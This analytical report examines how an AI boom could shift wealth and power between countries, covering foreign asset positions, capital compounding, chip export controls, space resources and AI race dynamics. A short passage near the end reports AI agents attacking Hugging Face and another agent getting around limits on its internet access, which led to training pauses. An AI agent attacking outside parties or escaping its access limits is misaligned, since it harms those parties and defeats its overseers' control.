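Foreigners own far more assets in the United States than Americans own abroad. *International Investment Position* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows that Americans owned $47.0 trillion of foreign assets in June 2026, while foreigners owned $69.4 trillion of American assets. The $22.4 trillion difference is about two thirds of annual US GDP.

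Yet the income that crossed the border was almost balanced. According to BEA's *U.S. International Transactions and Investment Position, 1st Quarter 2026 and Annual Update* (2026), Americans received $3.4 billion more than they paid in the last quarter of 2025, and the balance then turned slightly negative. For the two flows to match, each dollar Americans own abroad must bring in about 50 percent more income than each dollar foreigners own in the United States. One reason is probably that foreigners hold so many bonds. Another is that income statistics leave out gains in share prices.

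The $22.4 trillion figure is also uncertain. In June 2026 the BEA reduced its estimate for the end of 2025 from $27.5 trillion to $21.9 trillion, after changes that included a new way of valuing foreign companies' American subsidiaries.

An AI boom could make this balance look worse while making Americans much richer. If all American equities doubled in price, foreigners would gain about $20 trillion and Americans about $89 trillion, based on Treasury figures. The net position would fall to roughly minus $42 trillion, even though Americans would have received more than four fifths of the gain.

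### If ownership becomes the only source of income

Most people's income comes from wages, which limits how much ownership matters. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) asks what would happen if that changed. Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns, which they think was wrong about the past. Extra capital is less useful when workers already have plenty, as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As owners accumulate capital, each unit therefore earns less and wages rise, which has limited the effect of growing wealth on inequality.

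If machines could do everything workers do, this would stop. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output in such an economy as

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where L is the number of workers, M is the number of machines that replace them, K is other capital and A is technology. Suppose a country has four times as many workers as its rival, as China has compared with the United States. If both countries add 100 machine workers for every worker in the smaller one, their totals are 104 and 101. The larger population is then worth 3 percent.

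In Trammell and Patel's account, nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and more capital no longer reduces the return on it. An owner who starts with wealth W₀, earns a return r and saves a share s of it has

W(t) = W₀ × e^(srt)

after t years. Two owners' relative wealth depends only on what they started with, how much they save and what returns they earn. Small differences in saving matter more when returns are high. If one country saves 90 percent of its returns and another saves 80 percent, a return of 5 percent makes the first country 28 percent richer after 50 years. With a return of 20 percent, it is 2.7 times as rich.

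Poor countries have caught up by using imported machines to make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel conclude that if work needs no workers, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and countries' relative incomes per person stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. For example, a country with an income of $60,000 and capital of $300,000 per person earns four times as much per person as one with $15,000 and $30,000. That ratio would rise to about 10, even if both countries got AI on the same day.

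A country that is not first could therefore do well if it already owned a great deal. The head start would still matter because it would add to the leader's starting wealth. If two countries were equally wealthy and the leader's AI companies raised its wealth by 30 percent before the follower caught up, the leader would stay 30 percent ahead for as long as both saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. That advantage would last much longer than a few months' lead in AI capability.

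Returns might not stay equal, though. Large investors can hire better managers and buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. They observe that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American with an ordinary retirement account cannot. Countries with large state investment funds could benefit in the same way. A country that kept its savings in safe bonds would tend to fall behind.

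Natural resources offer poorer countries only limited help, because resources earn a small share of world income. Foreigners also own much of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

### What could break the link

Governments could tax capital, but in this world a tax would also affect growth. With a return of 20 percent and saving of 90 percent, a country's wealth grows at 18 percent a year. If its government takes a quarter of the return and spends it on pensions, growth falls to 13.5 percent, and after 20 years the country is about 40 percent as rich as it would have been. If the government invests the money instead, the country need not fall behind. Taxing the rich within one country therefore changes its position relative to others mainly through how the state uses the revenue.

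A follower could also tax factories on its territory that belong to the leader's investors, which would move income directly from those shareholders to the follower's treasury. The owners could respond by building elsewhere, and full automation would make this easier because a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce. If an investor with equal capital in two countries puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country will have twice as much of the capital as the other after about a decade with returns of 5 percent. With returns of 100 percent, this takes a year.

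They therefore think a capital tax would need international agreement. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American clients. Tax havens are easy to pressure today because their economies are small. But if a haven attracted enough self-multiplying capital, its economy might become larger than those of the countries trying to punish it.

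A government could seize foreign-owned factories. If the leader held a third of its wealth abroad and lost that third, it would never regain its old relative position by growing only as fast as other countries. Seizure would be less useful if the factories depended on AI that the leader could switch off. The threat of seizure might still matter, because an owner who feared losing the factory would accept higher taxes or a local partner.

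Heirs also break up fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect spendthrift heirs to become the main limit on dynasties, and expect families to use trusts, perhaps run by AI, to restrain them. Breaking up fortunes matters much more for inequality among families than for inequality among states. When an American fortune passes to four American children, America is as rich as before. The inheritance makes America poorer only if the heirs consume the capital, move abroad or leave it to foreigners.

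None of this applies if people remain necessary. Returns would then fall as machines multiplied, wages would rise, and a follower with many workers would share in the gains. The evidence so far favors this view. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily replace labor in the American economy. They accept that this was true in the past, so their argument depends on AI changing it sharply. They also expect the owners of land and other resources to receive most income eventually, once factories and solar panels fill the available space. Differences in starting wealth would therefore compound only after labor stopped being scarce and before land became scarce, which could be a short period if growth were fast.

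### A company that outgrows its state

So far this report has treated the leading state and its AI companies as being on the same side. In an appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, including its own country.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate AI research before its rivals and then use its better technology to buy most of the world's compute. Davidson adds that it could lobby for favorable rules or sabotage competitors. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality, but own few factories. It could not buy enough of them, because the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. It would have to multiply its own capital before another company caught up.

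Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine more months before it loses its lead. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If capital doubles every two months instead, the company has about $23 trillion after nine months, or 5 percent of the world's total. At the yearly doubling that Davidson expects soon after AGI, passing $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years even if nobody else built anything.

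He considers the outcome plausible but unlikely. In a later note he raised the odds somewhat, because the company would probably begin expanding with the much better AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion. A company also has an advantage over a country, since a single management can refuse any sale that would help rivals copy its technology.

Even this company might not make its home state dominant. Suppose it reaches $512 trillion and the home state's residents also own a quarter of the world's other $400 trillion in capital. Those residents would own 57 percent of the world's capital if foreigners owned 18 percent of the company, but only 44 percent if foreigners owned 42 percent of it. The government's share could be much smaller, and the company might have built most of its factories abroad.

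Such a company would be hard to tax because an ordinary profit tax works slowly. The company could report little taxable profit while it reinvested everything, and its first annual return might not be due for nine months. A government could tax the growth itself. If it took 21 percent of the new capital each month and used it for something else, the company would have about $189 trillion after nine months, well short of the rest of the world, so the tax would protect other countries. If the government instead took a 21 percent shareholding at the start, the company could still reach $512 trillion, and the home state's stake would be worth about $108 trillion.

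To do either, the government would need to know what the company owned and how good its AI was, without relying on the company's reports. It would need legal power over foreign subsidiaries and physical access to the data centers. It would also have to act within weeks and be able to run its own services if the company withdrew its AI. Davidson expects the company to fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government dependent on it, but he notes that any government would have strong security reasons to step in.

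*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) warns of a scenario in which security concerns turn AI companies into public-private partnerships within the security state. These partnerships absorb much of the economy and become able to punish countries and companies by denying them important applications. The state gains power, but its citizens may gain little. Carvalho favors competition policy as a remedy. This involves a trade-off for the leading state, because breaking up a monopoly makes the companies easier to control but lowers the prices they can charge foreign customers.

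### Proposals to share the gains

Several proposals would spread AI income more widely across borders. The best known is the *Windfall Clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away a share of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. The expected cost of signing early is low because no company knows whether it will earn such profits.

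Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company in the leading state has promised to give away half of any profit above 1 percent of that. If it earns $10 trillion, it gives away $4.4 trillion. Suppose also that the leader's national income is $40 trillion, including all of the profit, and the follower's is $20 trillion. If the money goes only to third countries, the leader's income falls to $35.6 trillion, and the ratio of its income to the follower's falls from 2 to 1.78. If everyone in the world gets an equal share and the follower has a sixth of the world's people, the ratio falls a little further, to about 1.7. Most of the fall comes from what the leader gives up, whoever receives the money.

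The clause would have no effect if competition kept profits low or the company never reported a profit. Five years after the proposal appeared, no leading AI company had publicly adopted it. OpenAI introduced something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter. Neither arrangement promised any country a share.

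An international fund could hold shares in AI companies for the benefit of countries without their own. On Trammell and Patel's assumptions, this would have a more lasting effect than cash, because a country that kept its shares and reinvested the returns would keep pace with the leader, while one that spent a grant would be back where it started. The fund would have to get the shares free or below the market price. The market price already reflects the profits investors expect, so a fund that paid it would gain only if AI did better than that.

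Trammell and Patel mention a related 2025 proposal by Bostrom, in which the countries at the frontier would merge their AI projects into a few huge companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities. The companies' shares would trade publicly, so foreigners could buy them. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global AI fund that would have helped poorer countries get compute, data and training, but would not have given them a claim on profits.

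Cheap or free access to AI services would raise output in the countries that used them, without giving those countries any of the AI companies' profits. It would therefore narrow the gap in GDP more than the gap in wealth. The provider could also withdraw the service, unless the model were open-weight.

Countries could also tax AI where people use it. Under one plan negotiated at the OECD, the largest multinationals would pay tax in their customers' countries on a quarter of their profit above 10 percent of revenue. If an AI company had revenue of 100, profit of 40 and 60 percent of its sales abroad, its excess profit would be 30. A quarter of that is 7.5, of which foreign governments could tax 4.5. At a tax rate of 20 percent, they would collect 0.9, or about 2 percent of the company's profit, which would barely change relative wealth.

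Negotiators published a draft treaty for the OECD tax deal in 2023, but the American government rejected the deal in January 2025. Without the United States, where most of the affected companies are based, the plan has little to redistribute. Some countries, including Britain and France, introduced their own taxes on digital companies' local revenue. These taxes need no treaty, but a company with few competitors can pass much of the cost on to its customers.

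## What a leader could do to keep its share, and how others could respond

Taxes on AI companies' foreign sales would move little income between countries, but stopping the sales could move much more. A leader that refused to sell AI or chips abroad would earn less now, but Davidson argues it would end up with a larger share of world output because other countries would copy less.

Suppose the leader and the follower each produce 100 a year. If the leader sells AI to the follower, the leader's income rises to 110 and the follower's to 120, and both then grow by 10 percent a year. If the leader bans the sales, both start at 100, and the leader still grows by 10 percent a year but the follower by only 7 percent. After ten years of the ban, the leader is 9 percent poorer than it would have been with the sales, but 32 percent richer than the follower instead of 8 percent poorer.

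### The price of cutting off trade

A leader could go further and stop trading with other countries altogether. No country can make advanced chips alone, so in Davidson's example every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its earlier level. If the United States had more than half of world output before the split, it still has more than half afterward and can then outgrow everyone else.

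With steady growth and a doubling time of D, a country needs D × log₂(3), or about 1.6 doubling times, to triple its output and get back to where it was. But in Davidson's model, growth depends on the combined size of the economies that trade with each other, so a country that leaves a large trading bloc also grows more slowly. The last column below shows the results of his model for a leader that starts with 60 percent of world output.

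| Doubling time before the split | Recovery at the same growth rate | Recovery if growth depends on size |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 40 years | 120 years |
| 1 year | 19 months | 4.8 years |
| 1 month | 7 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 1 week | 11 days | 34 days |

By the time the leader in the last column has recovered, its share has risen from 60 to 71 percent. Davidson suggests that a few weeks of slower growth might seem a small sacrifice for economic dominance. That would be true late in an industrial explosion, but soon after AGI, when he expects output to double about once a year, the leader would lose income for years.

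The example also assumes that everyone loses the same proportion of their output. If the leader lost two thirds and the rest of the world lost only half, because its members could still trade with each other, a leader that started with 60 percent of world output would fall to 50 percent. The United States is in a better position against China alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page collecting the group's research on the subject, puts China's exposure to disruptions in chip supply at 2.7 times America's. If a split cost America 4 percent of its output and China 2.7 times as much, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by almost 8 percent.

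Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one. If the separation were gradual, the leader's output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly than with free trade. The leader might also only threaten to separate, and use the threat to get a trade deal that still let it outgrow the others. For the threat to work, the others would have to believe the leader was willing to accept the losses from separating.

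### Companies, allies and voters

The leader's own companies would undermine a ban on foreign sales unless the government enforced it. Suppose ten AI companies can each earn 10 from a foreign sale, but each sale helps foreigners copy the technology, which later costs every one of the ten companies 4. Each company gains 6 by selling, whatever the others do, but if all ten sell, each earns 10 and loses 40.

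Chipmakers also worry that foreign competitors will take the sales they give up. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, models a full separation in which American chip companies lose all their Chinese revenue and companies in China, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea can take over the business. The lost revenue would have paid for some of the research that keeps American companies ahead.

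Export controls can hurt allies they do not target. New American rules from November 2026 make it harder for chip factories to ship advanced chips designed by certain foreign companies. Israeli designers cannot get the status that avoids the extra license, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm Holland & Knight.

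Davidson also doubts that American voters would accept a policy that shut out other democracies and made everyone poorer, including Americans. He describes two ways that some form of exclusion could still happen. A small group might seize power, use obedient AI to run the government and economy, and block any trade that spread technology. Or the United States and its allies might exclude only authoritarian countries, for reasons of security or ideology. He considers the alliance more likely, since export controls on AI chips are already a step towards it.

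### American chip controls in late 2026

American policy toward China loosened and then tightened within a year. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and a January 2026 rule let officials approve sales case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank IFP, estimates that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. China has ordered few of them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chip industry instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

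The November rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting access abroad to chips they cannot import. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute. That is less than 0.05% of the compute China already has. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

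Chips already abroad can also fall under the rules if a data center later starts renting them to Chinese companies, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), adds that if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This presumption gives suppliers a reason to ask data centers about their customers.

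Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, because American officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made two separate estimates, one from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from evidence about sellers inside China, and their ranges overlap substantially.

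Trade records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Lawmakers are also asking whether American officials mishandled a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, and House Democrats have requested its records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

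### Restricted models and promoted exports

The American government controls chips much more tightly than models. The November rules repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export chips worldwide and to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Holland & Knight confirms that the control on parameters is gone. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. But the repeal leaves AI companies to decide how widely to release their models.

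AI companies withhold some abilities because they fear misuse. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. Such a restriction also makes copying harder, since rivals cannot train on answers they never see. But the company loses sales, and most of the model's other abilities remain available to anyone who pays.

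At the same time, the United States promotes exports of its AI. An executive order from July 2025 set up a program to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications to other countries. The November rules fit this policy in one respect, because American companies can still send chips to their own data centers in the five newly restricted countries without a license, if they report on them.

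Selling AI to most of the world while restricting China's access makes sense for a US government that cares mainly about the size of its economy relative to China's. The sales bring in income and give American companies customers who might otherwise buy Chinese AI. They also help third countries grow, so the policy could widen America's lead over China while lowering America's share of world output.

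### Did the controls widen the gap?

About 72 percent of the AI compute built since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025, Epoch AI put China's share at 15 percent, but that figure came from a list of large computing clusters, so the difference does not show that China's share fell. RAND put Europe's share at about 5 percent.

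The country where compute is located does not necessarily control it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and some of that compute is outside the United States. Chinese companies have been able to rent foreign chips that do not count toward China's share.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how long the controls might delay China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. The American share is then about 12 million, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million for China, a ratio of roughly six to one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier discussion of copying, China would be about ten months behind, before accounting for any copying. A million extra H200s would reduce that lag to just under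 eight months, while without the smuggled chips it would have been about twelve.

So even large changes in the supply of chips lengthen or shorten the lag by only a couple of months. They affect output more, because a country with 50% more compute can run 50% more copies of a model.

The best evidence that export controls have held China back comes from its chip industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, the figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI concludes that the controls block the most important ways for Huawei to expand.

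But China might have less compute than the United States even without export controls, since American companies have spent far more on it. China has also ordered few H200s, so its own policy now accounts for part of the shortage. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of compute will rise from 11 to about 15 percent by 2031, so the controls may be slowing China without making it fall steadily further behind.

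The gap in model capability has not clearly widened, but China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Low prices in China probably explain some of that difference, though it is also what one would expect if Chinese companies could match American models but could not run them for as many customers. The controls have probably widened the economic gap more than the technical one.

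### Claiming the Sun's energy

A leader could make an otherwise temporary lead last by using it to claim resources in space. Davidson's main candidate is solar energy. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be far richer than one limited to the energy that reaches Earth.

He distinguishes two possibilities. In the weaker one, countries claim space resources in proportion to their output at the time. A leader that briefly had 90 percent of world output would claim 90 percent of the Sun's energy. It would keep that share after its technology had spread, but the claim would not increase it.

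If the first country to expand into space takes nearly everything, a leader with 60 percent of world output could end up with more than 90 percent of the solar system's energy. Davidson thinks this is plausible but doesn't reach a firm conclusion. Other countries might foresee this and insist on a share, or the leader might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty on Earth.

The head-start formula suggests that the stronger claim, that the first claimant takes nearly everything, holds only if the claimant has many doublings to itself and nobody stops it. Suppose two countries have solar collectors that build more collectors, so that each stock doubles every D years, and the leader starts T years earlier. The leader then has 2^(T/D) times as many collectors as the other country until no unclaimed sunlight is left. If doubling takes six months, a five-year head start gives the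 leader 99.9 percent of the total, and a six-month head start gives it 67 percent. If doubling takes five years, a six-month head start gives it 52 percent.

Space law offers the follower some protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, forbids "national appropriation" of outer space by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state cannot avoid the rule by acting through a company, because the treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space.

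It is less clear whether a country may keep what it extracts in space. A 2015 American law lets citizens own resources they obtain there, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement from 2020, state that extracting resources is not inherently appropriation. China and Russia have not signed them. The 1979 Moon Agreement would treat these resources as the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined it.

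The Outer Space Treaty does not mention sunlight. A country could claim that its solar collectors were only using sunlight, as satellites do now, even if they left little for anyone else. A lawyer could respond that this was appropriation by use, which the treaty prohibits. But no court could easily enforce that interpretation, and any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice. At the speeds Davidson considers, the leader might be unwilling to wait that long, or others might not have enough time to prepare.

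Even a state that fell behind could become very rich. If it got only a thousandth of the Sun's energy, it would have more than a million times as much as the whole Earth now receives from the Sun.

### A bloc that might split again

Countries might refuse to join a bloc that set out to outgrow the rest of the world, for fear that a majority of its members would later exclude them in the same way. Davidson gives four reasons they might join anyway. He finds two most convincing, that members might share an ideology and that a single government could prevent a breakaway. Members might also accept the risk, as people who stage coups do even though they set a precedent for being ousted themselves, or they might use AI to make binding promises never to split.

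The promises are hard to assess because nobody has built a system that could bind a government against its will. The point about coups is stronger than it looks, because a second split would add risk without lowering a member's average share. In his example of 100 equal members, each of the 51 who form the first bloc ends up with about 1/51 of the world economy. If 26 of them later exclude the other 25, a member picked at random has a 26 in 51 chance of getting 1/26, which still averages 1/51. A government that was willing to gamble would therefore still join.

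The members of a real bloc would differ in size, and the risk falls mostly on the smaller ones. If an American-led bloc produced 55 percent of world output and the United States alone produced 25 percent, the United States would already account for 45 percent of the bloc's output. A modest further gain from AI would let it outgrow its allies too. Those allies would have good reason to ask for guarantees before joining, such as shared ownership of data centers or a right to run the best models themselves.

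### Pooling, withholding and subsidies

Excluded countries could form a bloc. Countries outside the United States together have about 28 percent of AI compute. If they pooled it, the United States would have about 2.6 times as much compute as the bloc, compared with six times as much as China alone. The lag before copying would shrink from ten months to about five. But American companies own much of that compute, and much of the rest belongs to American allies. At a 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Chinese president Xi Jinping proposed a shared open-source AI community and cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That would spread access to Chinese AI without adding much compute.

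Size is also a problem for the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, argues that only a coalition can match the scale China gets from its protected home market and vast production capacity. A country that both sides would find hard to replace might therefore get good terms from each.

Some followers could withhold things the leader needs, such as Taiwan's chips. China has already tried this with rare-earth minerals, announcing sweeping export controls in October 2025. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended a rule that extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A later extension of the truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as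 trade, tech disputes linger*.

A threat to withhold inputs such as chips works best early on, while the leader has no substitute, but carrying it out would also hurt the country that makes it. A chip embargo by Taiwan would cripple the island's main export industry. RAND judges that Europe has limited influence even with its main levers, which include ASML's chipmaking machines. It warns that Europe may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and being marginalized economically and strategically.

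A follower can also subsidize an AI industry that is worse than the leader's. In the earlier example of a factory that buys AI, a second-best supplier reduced the highest price the best one could charge from almost 200 to 50. A government could spend up to 150 per factory to keep such a supplier in business and still come out ahead, even if every factory bought from the leader. China's reluctance to buy H200s has a similar logic, since customers who might otherwise choose Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, though in the meantime they have less compute than they could have had.

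All these responses would be more useful before the leader had pulled far ahead, as they were in Sytsma's simulations.

### Threats of force

States that could not catch up might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it comes close to dominance, first by cyberattack and then perhaps by bombing data centers. They think the threat alone might deter anyone from trying for a monopoly.

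A follower has the strongest reason to attack while it still has a chance of winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the follower would lose 20 by fighting even if it won, and its chance of winning is 40 percent this year and 10 percent next year. Attacking is then worth 20 to the follower on average this year and minus 10 next year, so by next year the leader would no longer have to offer it anything. To prevent war now, the leader would have to give the follower something worth at least 20 that the leader could not take back later, such as chips or a copy of its best model.

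The AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects the first state with superintelligent AI to dominate, but proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on its AI, and in return America would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits. He hopes this would avoid a last attempt at sabotage. The plan's weak point is its timing, because a leader that is certain to win no longer needs to keep its promises, and a rival that foresees this has a reason to act earlier.

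### Pauses and negotiated limits

Whether rivals could agree to slow down depends partly on how much the winner would gain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes a game in which two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. In a simplified version of the game, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of 100 and the other gets 20. A country that speeds up alone always wins, but the added danger of AGI built in a hurry lowers each country's payoff by R.

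If both countries go slowly, each has an even chance of winning and expects 60. A country that speeds up alone gets 100 − R, so it will speed up if R is below 40. Both then speed up and get 60 − R, which is less than if both had gone slowly. If R is above 40, neither gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly. But each still speeds up if it expects the other to, so they need some way to reassure each other.

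The threshold is half the difference between the winner's payoff and the loser's. If copying were so fast that the loser got 80 to the winner's 100, the threshold would fall to 10, and countries would agree to slow down over much smaller dangers. Abiri's argument that AI leads disappear within months would therefore make a slowdown easier to negotiate, if governments believed it. Governments that expect the leader to dominate the world will race even when the danger is grave.

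OpenAI has already slowed down on its own. In August 2026, after its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it announced a much broader pause after another agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. A two-week pause by the leader shortens a seven-month lead by two weeks at most, and by less if other American companies keep going or if Chinese companies were waiting to copy the next model. A seven-month pause across the whole American industry could erase the lead.

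An agreement between governments could preserve a lead or remove it. If both sides froze training on the same day, the leader would stay ahead for as long as the freeze lasted. If they instead agreed to cap capability, the leader would stop at the cap and the follower would reach it some months later. Leaders should therefore prefer a freeze and followers a cap. Under either agreement, the leader would keep its advantage in chips and could run more copies of whatever models were allowed.

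The United States and China have not agreed on anything of this kind. In September 2026 they announced a channel for AI safety and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said afterward that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. The new chip rules took effect that day, and Trump told the other leaders there that the United States would oppose any global regulation that slowed AI down.

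These talks could make accidental war less likely, but they do not affect how long a lead lasts. Limits on training would also be hard to verify. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, and each government would want a much better count of the other's chips before slowing down.
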